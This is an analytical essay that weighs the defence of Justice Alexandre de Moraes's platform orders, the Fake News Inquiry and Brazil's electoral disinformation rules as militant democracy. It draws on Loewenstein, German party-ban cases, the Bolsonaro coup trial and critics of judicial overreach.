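# The Defense of Alexandre de Moraes's Platform Orders and AI Election Rules as Militant Democracy

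## Militant democracy and how it entered Brazil's Supreme Court

Alexandre de Moraes is a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF), the country's constitutional court, which also tries senior politicians for crimes. From August 2022 to June 2024 he also presided over the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs elections, writes their rules and judges disputes about them. He has ordered online platforms to remove posts, block accounts and hand over data, and in 2024 he suspended the social network X throughout Brazil. The TSE adopted rules on the use of artificial intelligence in campaigns during his presidency.

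His critics call much of this censorship. His supporters answer that the courts had to act because the movement of Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, was trying to bring down Brazilian democracy. Several jurists on that side make the argument in terms of militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political freedoms of those who use them to destroy it.

### Loewenstein's theory and the German model

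Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist in exile in the United States, set out the doctrine in two articles in the *American Political Science Review*. In the first, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for taking power, not an ideology. In his account, a fascist party kept to the letter of the law and used free speech, assembly and seats in parliament to discredit the democratic order until it stopped working. The party also built up a private militia, but tried a coup only once resistance had worn down. Loewenstein thought a democracy had to respond with legislation and not with emotional propaganda of its own, because constitutional government can appeal only to reason.

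Loewenstein's warning example was the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between 1919 and 1933. Weimar had a law for the protection of the republic, passed in 1922 after the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. Bavaria defied it, and hostile or over-literal judges weakened it. Radical deputies attacked the republic under the protection of parliamentary immunity, and a ban on political uniforms lasted less than two months in 1932. Loewenstein admitted that the collapse had many causes, but held that the republic "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality".

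The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), sorts the defenses of Europe's surviving democracies into fourteen groups. They include bans on subversive parties, private militias and political uniforms, limits on parliamentary immunity, loyalty rules for soldiers and officials, and a political police. The ninth group covers restrictions on speech, such as laws in Czechoslovakia and Finland that made it a crime to spread false rumors. Loewenstein called restricting speech perhaps the thorniest problem of all. He conceded that the line between slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim" and that courts would have to settle a political question on legal grounds.

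West Germany wrote the idea into its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Article 18 lets the state take certain freedoms away from a person who uses them to fight the constitutional order, and article 79(3) prohibits amendments to the constitution's core principles. Article 21 declares unconstitutional those parties that "seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order", in the English text published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal election authority. The Federal Constitutional Court decides whether a party is unconstitutional, and it banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. As of 2017, those were the only two bans since the war, according to The Journal, an Irish news site.

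In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which would have been its third ban of a party. The judges found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and worked toward it systematically. But the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), said there were no indications that the party would succeed. The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a party ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" and treat a fair trial as indispensable. A case note on the judgment, *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), calls the added requirement the "potentiality" criterion. A German party ban therefore now requires proof of hostile aims, active pursuit of them, and some real prospect of success.

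### Three neighboring ideas

Ordinary criminal law is the easiest to distinguish from militant democracy. Loewenstein listed it first, but only to say that existing criminal codes could already deal with open rebellion and that a determined government with a loyal army could always put down a coup. He meant militant democracy for the earlier stage, when the enemy still appears to act lawfully. On January 8, 2023, Bolsonaro supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF. Prosecuting people for that, or for plotting a coup, requires no special doctrine. Militant democracy becomes relevant when a court blocks an account or removes a post before anyone has been convicted of anything.

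Emergency powers are harder to separate from militant democracy, because Loewenstein himself combined the two. He compared Europe's democracies to countries under siege, accepted the temporary suspension of fundamental rights, and wanted democracy rescued "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He counted Estonia as a success, although by his own account its president then held almost unlimited powers in a one-party system. The German provisions, by contrast, apply in normal times to particular parties and persons, and leave everyone else's rights intact.

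André Gustavo Corrêa de Andrade, an appeals judge in Rio de Janeiro, defends this later version in *A democracia militante no mundo contemporâneo* (2026). He argues that militant democracy has stopped being a doctrine of exception and become a permanent principle of democratic self-defense. He draws on the legal theorist Bastiaan Rijpkema, who reasons that democracy is the only regime able to correct its own mistakes, so a people who abolish it also lose the means to reverse that decision. Andrade acknowledges that governments could turn such a permanent power on their legitimate opponents, so he requires independent judicial review, concrete proof of antidemocratic conduct, due process and proportionality. These conditions owe more to postwar Germany than to Loewenstein, who never stated a general test of proportionality.

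Other Brazilian defenders disagree with Andrade about whether judges may act militantly only in exceptional periods. In *Democracia defensiva no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Rêgo and Oliveira (2023) argue that they may do so only in a "state of exception", meaning a period when people in the executive or the legislature are endangering the democratic state. (They do not mean the formal emergency regimes in Brazil's constitution, which only the president can decree.) The courts' extra latitude would then end with the danger, but someone would have to decide when the danger had ended. Andrade treats the latitude as permanent, so only his conditions limit it. The first condition, independent judicial review, is hard to apply when the court under review is the highest in the country.

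The third related concept is defensive democracy. In *Democracia defensiva*, Tarsila Fernandes (2021), then an adviser to an STF justice, presents it as a distinct theory and prefers the term, partly because she thinks "militant" sounds partisan. She limits militant democracy to keeping totalitarian parties and groups out of political competition, and finds it in article 17 of Brazil's constitution, which makes the freedom to found parties subject to respect for the democratic regime. She defines defensive democracy more broadly, as the reaction of one branch of government to any group or situation that disturbs democratic normality. One of her examples is from June 2020, when the president of Congress sent back, unexamined, a decree that let the education minister appoint university heads without consulting the universities.

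The distinction between the two terms is less clear than Fernandes suggests. Loewenstein's fourteen groups went well beyond parties to cover rumors, uniforms and foreign newspapers, and Rêgo and Oliveira treat the terms as largely the same. Her version does lower the threshold for a response. The German court asks whether a named party has hostile aims and a chance of achieving them, while "any situation" that affects normality could include a great deal of ordinary politics. Fernandes acknowledges that the limits are controversial for both theories, and she asks that any response be proportionate to the attack.

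### The courts and the rapporteur

The STF has eleven justices, and each case goes to one of them, normally by lot. That justice, the rapporteur, manages the case and can issue urgent orders alone, which the other justices review afterwards. Fernandes describes an uncontroversial example from 2020, when Moraes, as rapporteur, acted alone to suspend the Bolsonaro government's restriction on public access to official information during the pandemic. The full court then confirmed his order unanimously. In a criminal inquiry, the rapporteur also authorizes searches and other intrusive measures, while the prosecutor-general, who heads the federal prosecution service, normally decides whether to seek charges before the STF.

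The TSE overlaps with the STF, which can review its rules. Under the constitution, three of the TSE's seven members are STF justices, and one of those three presides. The TSE also acts partly as a legislator, and shortly before the 2022 runoff it issued a resolution against electoral disinformation. The resolution, as quoted in Fachin (2022), forbids anyone to publish or share facts that are known to be untrue, or gravely out of context, and that harm the integrity of the electoral process. The prosecutor-general asked the STF to suspend it. Justice Edson Fachin, the rapporteur, refused on his own authority and referred his decision to the full court. The prosecutor-general appealed (Procuradoria-Geral da República, *Ações Direta de Constitucionalidade 7.261/DF*, 2022).

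### The Fake News Inquiry

Moraes's role dates to March 14, 2019, ten weeks into Bolsonaro's presidency, when the STF's president, José Antonio Dias Toffoli, signed a short order opening Inquiry 4781, soon known as the Fake News Inquiry. It covered fraudulent news, false accusations, threats and defamation affecting the honor and security of the court, its members and their families. The order named no suspects, and no prosecutor had asked for it. Toffoli picked Moraes to run the inquiry instead of assigning it by the usual draw.

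Toffoli based the inquiry on article 43 of the court's internal rules. The article lets the court's president open an inquiry, or delegate the task to another justice, when a crime occurs on the court's premises and involves a person under its jurisdiction. Online threats do not occur on the premises, but according to Rêgo and Oliveira, Toffoli argued that the justices are themselves the court, so an attack on them anywhere counts as an attack on it. Rêgo and Oliveira support the inquiry, but they call this reading ingenious and at odds with the rule's wording.

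Raquel Dodge, then prosecutor-general, wanted the inquiry closed. According to the newspaper Hora do Povo, she complained that her office had no access to the secret file and argued that a prosecutor's decision to shelve an investigation binds the court. Moraes treated her move to close the inquiry as a request that needed the court's approval, and rejected it. Dodge's successor, Augusto Aras, defended the inquiry's legality in October 2019 but asked for its suspension in May 2020, after federal police had carried out 29 search warrants, Brasil de Fato reported. In his argument to the STF, published by the Procuradoria-Geral da República, he accepted that article 43 was valid.

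A small party, Rede Sustentabilidade, had meanwhile challenged Toffoli's order in a constitutional action, ADPF 572. The party argued, among other things, that the order usurped the prosecutors' role and was too vague. According to Mendes's summary in *ADPF 572 MC / DF*, it complained that the order didn't identify the possible suspects or where the events took place. On June 18, 2020, ten of the eleven justices upheld the inquiry, Brasil de Fato reported. The majority therefore included Toffoli, who had opened the inquiry, and Moraes, who ran it. Marco Aurélio Mello dissented, holding that article 43 had not survived the adoption of the 1988 constitution and that free expression protected the statements under investigation.

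The majority based its decision on the circumstances at the time, when people were calling for the closure of the court, for the death or imprisonment of its members and for disobedience to its rulings. Celso de Mello's opinion in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *ADPF 572 MC / DF* (2020) discusses the calls for disobedience at length and treats compliance with judicial decisions as essential to a democratic order. The court declared Toffoli's order constitutional only in those circumstances. It also required that prosecutors be able to follow the inquiry and that defense lawyers have access to the evidence already on file. The inquiry could cover only statements that put judicial independence at real risk through threats to the justices or their families. It had to exclude journalism and ordinary posts unless they were part of schemes of financing and mass distribution.

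Militant democracy entered the court's reasoning in the same judgment. Fachin, the rapporteur, wrote that the ideas he was applying echoed Loewenstein but differed in their aim. As Rêgo and Oliveira quote him, the aim was to restrain particular acts that abuse constitutional rights to suppress the rights of others, rather than to abolish groups or parties. Gilmar Mendes cited the German party bans. Fernandes had presented the ruling as defensive democracy in practice though not in name, but she finished her article before either opinion was public.

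The order of events weakens the ruling. Fernandes acknowledges that the inquiry looked unlikely to survive in 2019, and that by mid-2020 the threats had come to light and the attacks had grown worse. These developments were a good reason to have an inquiry in 2020, but they give less support to the conclusion that the court's president had been entitled to open one fifteen months earlier.

### How Brazil departs from the model, and the defense in four premises

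In the classic model, legislators write general rules in advance, the government or parliament invokes them against an opposition movement, and a court makes the final decision. Czechoslovakia's 1933 law, which Loewenstein admired, let the government dissolve a party and left the final decision to an administrative tribunal. In Brazil the movement held the presidency, so the usual fear that those in power will use militant democracy to keep their rivals out did not fit the first years of the inquiry very well. But the classic separation of roles was also lost, because the STF was the target of the attacks, opened the investigation, and would judge the results. It also had no statute made for the purpose and worked case by case while the erosion was under way, often by trial and error, as Rêgo and Oliveira concede. The TSE's resolutions are closer to the classic model because they are general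 rules, but judges write those too.

A defense of Moraes therefore has to show that Brazil's situation justified the departures from the German model, and cannot rely on that model's legitimacy alone. This argument requires four premises.

1. The threat was grave. Andrade describes the January 8 attacks as the foreseeable result of a manufactured story about stolen elections, and places Bolsonaro's government alongside those that hollow out democracy by legal means. The premise has to hold at the time of each measure, including those that came years before the attacks.

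2. Other institutions failed. Rêgo and Oliveira argue that to insist on the prosecutors' monopoly would have meant impunity, because the prosecutor-general sympathized with Bolsonaro. That describes Aras, who took office in September 2019. When the inquiry opened, the prosecutor-general was Dodge, and her complaint was that the court had shut her out. Aras did tell the STF that prosecutors had shelved dozens of files Moraes had sent them, even though some might have contained evidence of crimes. Defenders can read this as neglect. It is also what one would expect from an office that considered the whole inquiry invalid.

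3. The measures were lawful and proportionate. The vote of June 2020 is the main support for the first half of this, though it covers the opening of the inquiry, within stated limits, and not every order Moraes later issued under it. Proportionality has to be shown order by order.

4. The measures worked. Andrade credits the STF and the TSE with a decisive part in defending the constitutional order, and lists among the means suspensions from office, arrests, the removal of online content and the ruling that barred Bolsonaro from running for office. He adds a reservation of his own, that the response was mostly punitive and reactive and did too little about the financing and organization behind the extremism.

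## The argument that the measures were necessary to stop a coup

Five months after the January 8 attacks, Oscar Vilhena Vieira, a professor of constitutional law at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo, defended the STF's conduct in an article for Fundação FHC's *Journal of Democracy em Português* (2023). He treats militant democracy more as a posture officials adopt than as a set of special laws. In his view, Brazil's constitution and criminal code already contain the tools, and a court acts militantly when it uses them fully against concrete threats while still respecting fundamental rights.

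According to Vilhena Vieira, Bolsonaro polarized the country through social media, used decrees and appointments to get around a Congress that would not pass his program, and incited the military against the civilian powers. The STF first responded by speeding up its ordinary judicial review. It gave a first decision within the year in 33.9 percent of the cases filed against the government in 2019 and 68.5 percent in 2020. The court became militant, in Vilhena Vieira's sense of the word, when it began opening criminal inquiries itself because other agencies had not. Moraes issued many of his platform orders in such inquiries.

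Two justices have made the same case for their own court. Moraes (2023), in a March lecture titled *Brazil’s Supreme Court and the Defense of Democracy*, described a worldwide far-right campaign that attacked the press first, then voting, and then the judiciary. Luís Roberto Barroso, speaking at the Hoover Institution while president of the STF, called the Fake News Inquiry "very atypical" but the only way to avoid the worst. The jurist Ademar Borges (2025), in *Democracia militante no Brasil*, which has a preface by Barroso, proposes reserving the doctrine for a "qualified threat" to democracy's capacity to correct itself. This is much narrower than Fernandes's idea of a reaction to any situation that disturbs democratic normality.

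Isadora Silva (2024), in *Democracia militante*, objects that militant democracy damages the foundations it is supposed to protect. She compares it with illiberal democracy, in which a government keeps elections and courts but erodes the rights behind them. She grants that the two have opposite aims but argues that they share methods, since both relax basic rights while keeping the institutions in place. A state that adopts militant methods is therefore harmed both by its enemies and by its own lowered standards. Officials with other aims can also later use the same methods.

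Silva criticizes Loewenstein's doctrine rather than any particular order by Moraes. Vilhena Vieira concedes that Loewenstein's version left room for abuse, and he requires courts to stay within fundamental rights. If courts comply, this requirement answers the first half of Silva's objection. It does not answer the second half, because a future STF with a different majority could cite the June 2020 ruling to open inquiries into its own critics.

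### The plot and the trial

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva narrowly defeated Bolsonaro in October 2022. Bolsonaro did not concede, and thousands of his supporters camped outside army barracks to demand a coup. In December the authorities foiled an attempt to blow up a tanker truck near Brasília's airport, and one suspect admitted he wanted to provoke the armed forces into intervening. After January 8, investigators found a draft decree at the home of Anderson Torres, Bolsonaro's former justice minister. According to Vilhena Vieira, it would have imposed a state of defense, one of the constitution's emergency regimes, on the TSE's headquarters. A commission with eight members from the Defense Ministry would then have restored the "correctness" of the election. In November 2024 the Federal Police accused Bolsonaro and 36 others of trying to overthrow Brazil's democratic institutions. The police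 said the plot included a plan to assassinate Lula, his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, and Moraes.

On September 11, 2025, a five-justice panel of the STF convicted Bolsonaro by four to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The crimes were attempted coup, attempted violent abolition of the democratic rule of law, membership in an armed criminal organization, and two offenses of damage to property. Moraes, the rapporteur, argued that the attacks on the voting machines had prepared the ground for a coup in case Bolsonaro lost, and that Bolsonaro then tried and failed to persuade the heads of the armed forces to support one. In four trials between September and December, the panel convicted 29 of 31 defendants.

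Luiz Fux, the dissenting justice, argued that the STF had no jurisdiction because the defendants no longer held office, and that if it did, all eleven justices should have heard the case. He also said the defense had too little time to study an enormous file. On the merits, he held that an attempted coup requires conduct capable of installing an authoritarian regime, and that Bolsonaro had only "considered" measures to stay in power. He thought the crime of coup did not cover a president trying to keep his office, and he would not hold the defendants responsible for what the rioters did.

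Fux's argument about jurisdiction is hard to reconcile with his record, because he had earlier voted to convict hundreds of January 8 rioters, who had never held office, without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. His argument about capability is more substantial. Cármen Lúcia, in the majority, replied that the law has to punish the attempt, since after a successful coup no one would be left to judge it. But her reply does not settle how far a plan must go before it counts as an attempt. Fux also held that the coup charge and the abolition charge describe a single crime. Borges, who defends the prosecutions, likewise treats the lesser offense as absorbed by the greater in the circumstances of January 8.

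Fux voted to convict Walter Braga Netto, a general and Bolsonaro's running mate in 2022, and Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's former aide, of attempting to abolish the democratic rule of law by violence. All five justices therefore agreed that people very close to Bolsonaro had committed that offense. Solid evidence supports the premise that the threat was grave in late 2022.

The argument is weaker for the earlier measures. Moraes dates the start of the plot to June 2021, when the Fake News Inquiry was already more than two years old, so his orders before then need another justification. Vilhena Vieira cites the threats to the justices and a rally in April 2020 where Bolsonaro joined protesters who wanted to close Congress and the STF. These were serious, but they did not amount to a plan to overturn an election.

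Another objection to the trial is that Moraes was victim, investigator and judge at once. According to the police, he was one of the three men the plotters meant to kill. He also supervised the investigation and cast the first vote to convict. His defenders can reply that a defendant should not be able to disqualify a judge by threatening him, and that without Moraes's vote the panel would still have convicted Bolsonaro by three to one. The first reply is strong when someone threatens the whole court, because otherwise no justice could sit. It is weaker here because the alleged plan singled out one STF justice and another could have taken the case. The vote count does not fully answer the objection either, since a rapporteur authorizes the searches and so shapes the evidence on which his colleagues vote. Barroso himself told the Hoover Institution audience that the STF's power to try politicians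 is "a bad institutional arrangement" and that he would gladly give it up.

### What prosecutors and Congress did

In his June 2020 opinion, Fachin justified the Fake News Inquiry partly by an "unequivocal" absence of action from the bodies that should have investigated. But the prosecutor-general's record is more mixed. In April 2020 the office of Augusto Aras, the prosecutor-general, asked the STF to open an inquiry into the protests outside army barracks. Eight days later the court opened another at the office's request, into a claim by Sergio Moro, the outgoing justice minister, that President Bolsonaro had tried to interfere with the Federal Police.

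The case that Aras's office failed to act is stronger from 2021. When the office asked the STF to close the inquiry into the protests, Moraes opened a new one, which let the investigation continue. Most of the justices endorsed the maneuver. In December 2021, against the office's advice, he opened an inquiry into Bolsonaro's conduct during the pandemic. Prosecutors had argued that a Senate committee was already investigating the same facts. Vilhena Vieira defends these steps as a way to limit the president's capture of the agencies meant to check him. After Bolsonaro left office, the prosecutor-general's office asked for three inquiries into the January 8 attacks.

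But a captured prosecutor and an honest one who sees no crime both ask to close the file. If the rapporteur can always open another, he overrides both of them, and accusing and judging are no longer separate even when the prosecutor is honest. Moraes acknowledged the principle in his own lecture, where he praised the independence of Brazil's prosecutors and said that the judiciary "does not act ex officio", meaning on its own initiative, although the Fake News Inquiry began that way.

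Bolsonaro's veto of part of a 2021 bill helps the defenders more than anything in Aras's files. The bill replaced the dictatorship-era national security law with new crimes against the democratic order, and the part he vetoed allowed a substitute criminal action when prosecutors failed to act. A mostly conservative Congress had therefore seen the same gap as the STF, and Bolsonaro, the president with the most to gain from it, kept it open. But Congress had tried to close the gap by statute, not by letting judges start cases.

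Congress did act against Bolsonaro, contrary to the claim that it did nothing. It rejected his constitutional amendment to bring back paper ballots, after Barroso went to Congress to argue against it, and the Senate quickly dismissed Bolsonaro's petition to impeach Moraes. Moraes said in the same lecture that the two houses had blocked every attempt to co-opt or dominate the STF. But they did not hold Bolsonaro to account. The speaker of the lower house left more than a hundred requests for his impeachment pending while legislators gained control over more of the budget, and the Senate opened its pandemic inquiry only after the STF ordered it to. The weaker premise that nobody else was going to punish the president while he was in office still holds.

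### Whether the measures worked

Vilhena Vieira calls the defense of Brazilian democracy a success because the regime survived, but he also credits its survival to Congress, the press, business federations and unions that backed the electoral system, foreign governments that vouched for it, and military commanders who refused to go along with the plot. The commanders' refusal most directly explains why the plot failed, and Moraes also relied on it when he told the panel that Bolsonaro could not gather enough military support. Whether the STF's firmness influenced the commanders is unknown. Barroso said at the Hoover Institution that he had no doubt many people were working for a coup, but that he did not know how close they had come.

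Ana Laura Barbosa compiled the database of 198 cases and inquiries behind Vilhena Vieira's article. In *Alexandre de Moraes and Shaken Democracy in Brazil* (June 2025), she concludes that no one can yet estimate accurately whether Moraes's efforts succeeded, or how much of any success was due to him. His orders may have restrained a coordinated network that spread disinformation and antidemocratic speech, but they may also have backfired by giving the far right a story of persecution to tell.

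Barbosa is more certain about the harms. Moraes made most of these decisions in secret inquiries that the court itself had opened, and his reasoning did not clearly separate insulting a justice from inciting an uprising against the court. She accepts that Bolsonaro had found ways around the institutions that should have controlled him, and that some people think this justifies excesses, but she still wants the harms taken into account.

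The effects of Moraes's orders after the January 8 attacks are easier to see than those of his earlier account blocks. After the attacks he ordered the authorities to clear the camps outside the barracks within 24 hours, suspended the governor of the Federal District, and had Torres arrested. These orders acted directly on the people and places involved. Any effect of the account blocks in the preceding years depended on changing what millions of people read and believed, and the blocks did not prevent either the camps or the attack. A defender can say that things would have been worse without them, but nobody has the evidence to show or refute that.

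The October 2026 election has not settled the matter. Lula won with about 51.8 percent of the vote, and his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, refused to accept the result. By then the STF had sent the elder Bolsonaro to prison for a plot that began with false claims about the voting system. The result is compatible with the measures having succeeded if their aim was to keep an antidemocratic movement from taking power. But the convictions did not deter Flávio from rejecting his defeat, and the close vote is at least consistent with Barbosa's rebound effect.

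### The businessmen's messages

Shortly before the September 7 Independence Day celebrations in 2022, Moraes authorized a raid on a group of businessmen who had texted one another about a possible coup. He also gave investigators access to their electronic data. Vilhena Vieira lists the decision among the STF's militant acts and notes its enormous impact in business circles, but does not assess whether it was proportionate.

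There is a reasonable case for the measures. On the same holiday a year earlier, Bolsonaro had publicly warned Fux, then the STF's president, to bring Moraes into line or see the court "suffer what we do not want". The Federal Police had again noticed antidemocratic groups mobilizing. Coups need money, which these men had. Investigators often cannot tell idle talk from a plan without looking further, and a search requires suspicion, not proof.

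But the messages by themselves were poor grounds for suspicion. The 2021 law makes it a crime to try to abolish democracy through violence or serious threat, or to *publicly* incite the armed forces against the civilian powers. Telling friends in a private chat that one would welcome a coup is neither crime. It also falls short of the STF's own standard for the Fake News Inquiry, which covered only statements that put judicial independence at real risk.

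The raid was therefore justifiable only if Moraes had more evidence than the messages, such as signs of payments or contact with organizers. The later discovery of a coup plot showed that the threat was real, but it does not justify the raid. A judge has to justify a search by what he knew when he ordered it, and the network that the STF punished in 2025 came mainly from Bolsonaro's government and the armed forces.

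### Open-ended powers and the Banco Master affair

Several defenders agree that the court should now step back. Vilhena Vieira wrote in 2023 that the threats no longer came from the center of power, so the court had to scale back its militant posture. He repeated Fachin's warning that too large a dose turns the remedy into poison. Barroso said at the Hoover Institution that "the exceptional times are over", though the STF still had to decide the cases those times had produced. Neither named a date or a procedure for ending the inquiries. The STF renewed the Fake News Inquiry several times, and the inquiry had run for more than five years when Barroso spoke.

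Critics object that powers without an end date stop being emergency powers. Rêgo and Oliveira would let the powers lapse once the danger passes, but Flávio Bolsonaro's refusal to accept the 2026 result shows how hard that limit is to apply. Anyone who wants to extend the powers can cite his refusal as proof that the threat has returned, and could make the same argument after every disputed election.

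The Banco Master affair has meanwhile tested who checks the justices. In September 2026 André Mendonça, another STF justice, unsealed a Federal Police report on contacts between Moraes and Daniel Vorcaro, the banker at the center of the case. Souza and Holanda (2026) reported in *Mensagens de Vorcaro mergulham Supremo em crise sem precedentes* that the police report also mentioned the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, and the head of the Federal Police. Gonet's office asked the court to annul everything in the police report that concerned Moraes.

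The allegations, which come from police and journalists and are not court findings, concern money and access. Moraes's wife had a R$131 million contract with the bank, and *O Estado de S. Paulo* found that the file's metadata recorded edits by a user named "Ministro Alexandre de Moraes", according to InfoMoney's *Moraes analisou contrato de R$ 131 mi entre sua mulher e Master* (2026). The metadata identify an account, not who used it. Verenicz's *Caso Vorcaro* (2026) reports that the points before the STF included recovered messages and meetings with the banker. In November, a further claim that Moraes may have signaled a vote to Vorcaro, who was by then in jail, emerged from a rejected police report. Moraes had not replied to it by November 13, according to Carlos Silva's *Brazil Judge Faces New Claim Over Banker* (2026).

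This is relevant to Andrade's condition that someone independent must review those who wield militant powers, though not to whether Bolsonaro plotted a coup. Some checks have worked. The police wrote the reports, a colleague unsealed one, and newspapers pursued the story. The formal checks look weaker. The STF tries its own members for ordinary crimes, and Fachin, now its president, had left open how it would handle Moraes's involvement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fachin não esclarece rumo do caso Master no STF* (2026). The Senate can remove a justice by impeachment, but Borges argues that the current impeachment rules already protect the justices' independence too little.

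That leaves the prosecutor-general, Gonet. *4 Brazil Justices' Files Go to Prosecutor* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that by November 20 the police had given the STF reports on ten justices mentioned in the bank's data, and that four of the files had gone on to Gonet. A mention in the data is not an accusation, and no further step had been reported by early December. Gonet's request to annul the material on Moraes may have sound legal grounds, as Aras's requests to close inquiries may have had. But the STF treated Aras's requests as a reason to bypass the prosecutor, and no one outside the court can bypass Gonet.

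## Platform orders and the reply to free-speech critics

Moraes issued platform orders in two capacities, as rapporteur of criminal inquiries at the STF and, until June 2024, as president of the TSE. In the STF inquiries, the Federal Police or prosecutors normally investigate, but Moraes himself orders platforms to block accounts and hand over users' data, mostly under seal. The Economist's profile *The judge who would rule the internet* (2025) reports that platforms usually have only hours to comply and that users often never learn why they lost their accounts. He has suspended hundreds of accounts, but the total is not public because the Fake News Inquiry is secret.

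A company that does not comply faces fines and then stronger measures. IDSA, an Indian defense research institute, describes an early example from 2020, when Twitter (now X) said it lacked the information to carry out an order against posts and accounts. Moraes supplied the information, added a fine and gave the company 24 hours to comply. Twitter blocked the accounts, but people could still see them from abroad, or from Brazil through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. On July 28, Moraes ordered a wider block.

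Appeals against Moraes's orders go to his colleagues, usually on the First Chamber, a panel of five justices that includes him. In August 2024 the panel held that X could not appeal against account blocks on behalf of its users. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, objected in its *GNI Statement on Brazil’s Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* (2024) that this leaves the appeal to account holders, who may not know about the order or have the means to fight it. It also pointed out that Moraes had taken part in reviewing his own orders.

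### The October 2022 resolution

On October 20, 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff, the TSE gave its president new powers over online content. Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.714, de 20 de outubro de 2022* (2022) bans electoral disinformation and gives platforms two hours to comply with a TSE removal order before an hourly fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 begins. From two days before the vote until three days after it, they have one hour.

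If the full TSE has already ruled against a piece of disinformation, its president can issue a written order, listing each web address, to remove identical content elsewhere. Peduzzi (2022) reported that when the TSE approved the rule, Moraes said its purpose was to spare someone who has won a removal from needing a new case for each copy of the same falsehood. He also told the TSE that episodes of political violence through social media had risen by 436 percent since the 2018 campaign.

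The power to extend removals is narrower than it sounds, because the president does not decide alone what is false. But he alone judges which posts count as identical, and the people who posted the copies were not parties to the first case. They could include a journalist who reposted a false video to rebut it.

Two other articles in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) resolution go further. One allows the temporary suspension of accounts whose owners persistently publish false or out-of-context information about the electoral process, and bars the owners from opening new ones. The other lets the court's president suspend access for up to 24 hours to a platform that repeatedly disobeys orders, with the period doubling at each further offense. Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Petição Inicial AJCONST/PGR Nº 743894/2022* (2022) challenged both articles, along with the removal rules, as new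 law that the TSE had no power to make. The STF later upheld the resolution as constitutional.

The TSE also acted without formal orders. According to Jost and Brito Cruz's *X vs. Brazil* (2024), it monitored social media during Moraes's presidency and reported posts through the platforms' own complaint channels. A platform that removes a post after such a report acts under its own rules, so the user has no court decision to appeal.

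### The supporters' four replies

Supporters answer the charge of censorship partly by pointing out that Brazil has no First Amendment. Its courts weigh speech against other rights, such as honor and equality, and Moraes often repeats that "freedom of expression is not freedom of aggression", according to The Brazilian Report's *Alexandre de Moraes*. Brazilian law does restrict speech more than American law. For instance, it punishes insults more severely when the target is a public official. This argument answers only those critics who treat the American rule as universal, and many rely on other standards. Revista Oeste, a conservative Brazilian magazine, appeals to articles 5 and 220 of Brazil's own constitution, and the Global Network Initiative applies the international standards of legality, necessity and proportionality. A judge who weighs rights also has to show how he weighed them,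 but The Brazilian Report finds that Moraes spends little time justifying his most severe orders.

Defenders also reply that a coordinated attack on an election is conduct as well as opinion. Barbosa sees Moraes's orders as a reaction to the part of Bolsonaro's method that relied on speech. Some posts clearly went beyond opinion. Moraes told The Economist about an anonymous one that gave a justice's travel plans and urged people to stab him at the airport.

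But coordination must be proved for each account. The TSE's resolution does not require this proof, because it covers persistent publication of false claims, which one person who believes them can do alone. Moraes has also acted against ordinary political campaigning. *Musk's X Banned in Brazil* (Meyer and Bustamante, 2024) reports that he ordered the suspension of the messaging service Telegram for discrediting a bill to regulate platforms and for having no legal representative in the country. Telegram complied within hours. Even if its campaign was misleading, Telegram was taking part in politics by opposing a bill in Congress.

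Meyer and Bustamante, two law professors at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, are more persuasive when they argue that companies must obey local courts. They rely on the legal philosopher Gerald Postema, who holds that the rule of law requires everyone, including billionaires, to answer to the same rules. They add that X agreed in 2024 to suspend accounts linked to opponents of Turkey's president, so its refusal in Brazil did not follow from a general principle. The argument establishes that X should have complied while it contested the orders, but not that the orders were lawful, and it is weaker where the court has denied the company an appeal.

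Finally, supporters note that a panel of Moraes's colleagues reviewed and upheld his orders, which makes it hard to describe him as a lone rogue judge. Meyer and Bustamante defend the court's authority over X, but they think panel confirmation does not make the STF accountable when so many decisions begin with one justice. They cite a newspaper's count of about 20 inquiries under Moraes. Review also comes after the order has taken effect, and outsiders cannot assess the review of a sealed order.

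### The magazine article

One of the first orders in the Fake News Inquiry is the easiest to judge. In 2019 Moraes made the magazine Crusoé take down an article about Toffoli, the justice who had opened the inquiry and chosen him to run it. The article drew on a document that linked Toffoli, under the nickname "friend of my father's friend", to a businessman convicted of bribery. Crusoé's *Os 7 erros de Luís Roberto Barroso* maintains that the document proved to be authentic. Moraes reversed the order after a public outcry. He later told The Economist that he changed his mind because he had received more information.

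None of the supporters' replies justifies this order. The article was journalism about a public official, not part of a coordinated attack, and the STF's June 2020 ruling later excluded most journalism from the inquiry. Defenders can fairly say that the mistake was brief and that the court learned from it. But Moraes corrected it because a magazine with readers and lawyers protested in public, and the owner of a small account under a sealed order cannot count on a similar protest.

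### Blocking whole accounts

Critics call account blocks prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, because a block also prevents future posts from the account, while a removal order applies to a post already published. Revista Oeste objects that Moraes silences people for what they might write as well as for what they have written.

Defenders can answer that removing single posts does not stop a person who repeatedly uses an account to commit a crime. In his order against X, Moraes reported that Bolsonaro supporters whose accounts he had already suspended had returned and resumed their threats. Courts in many countries likewise forbid a stalker to contact a victim, even though some of the blocked messages would have been harmless.

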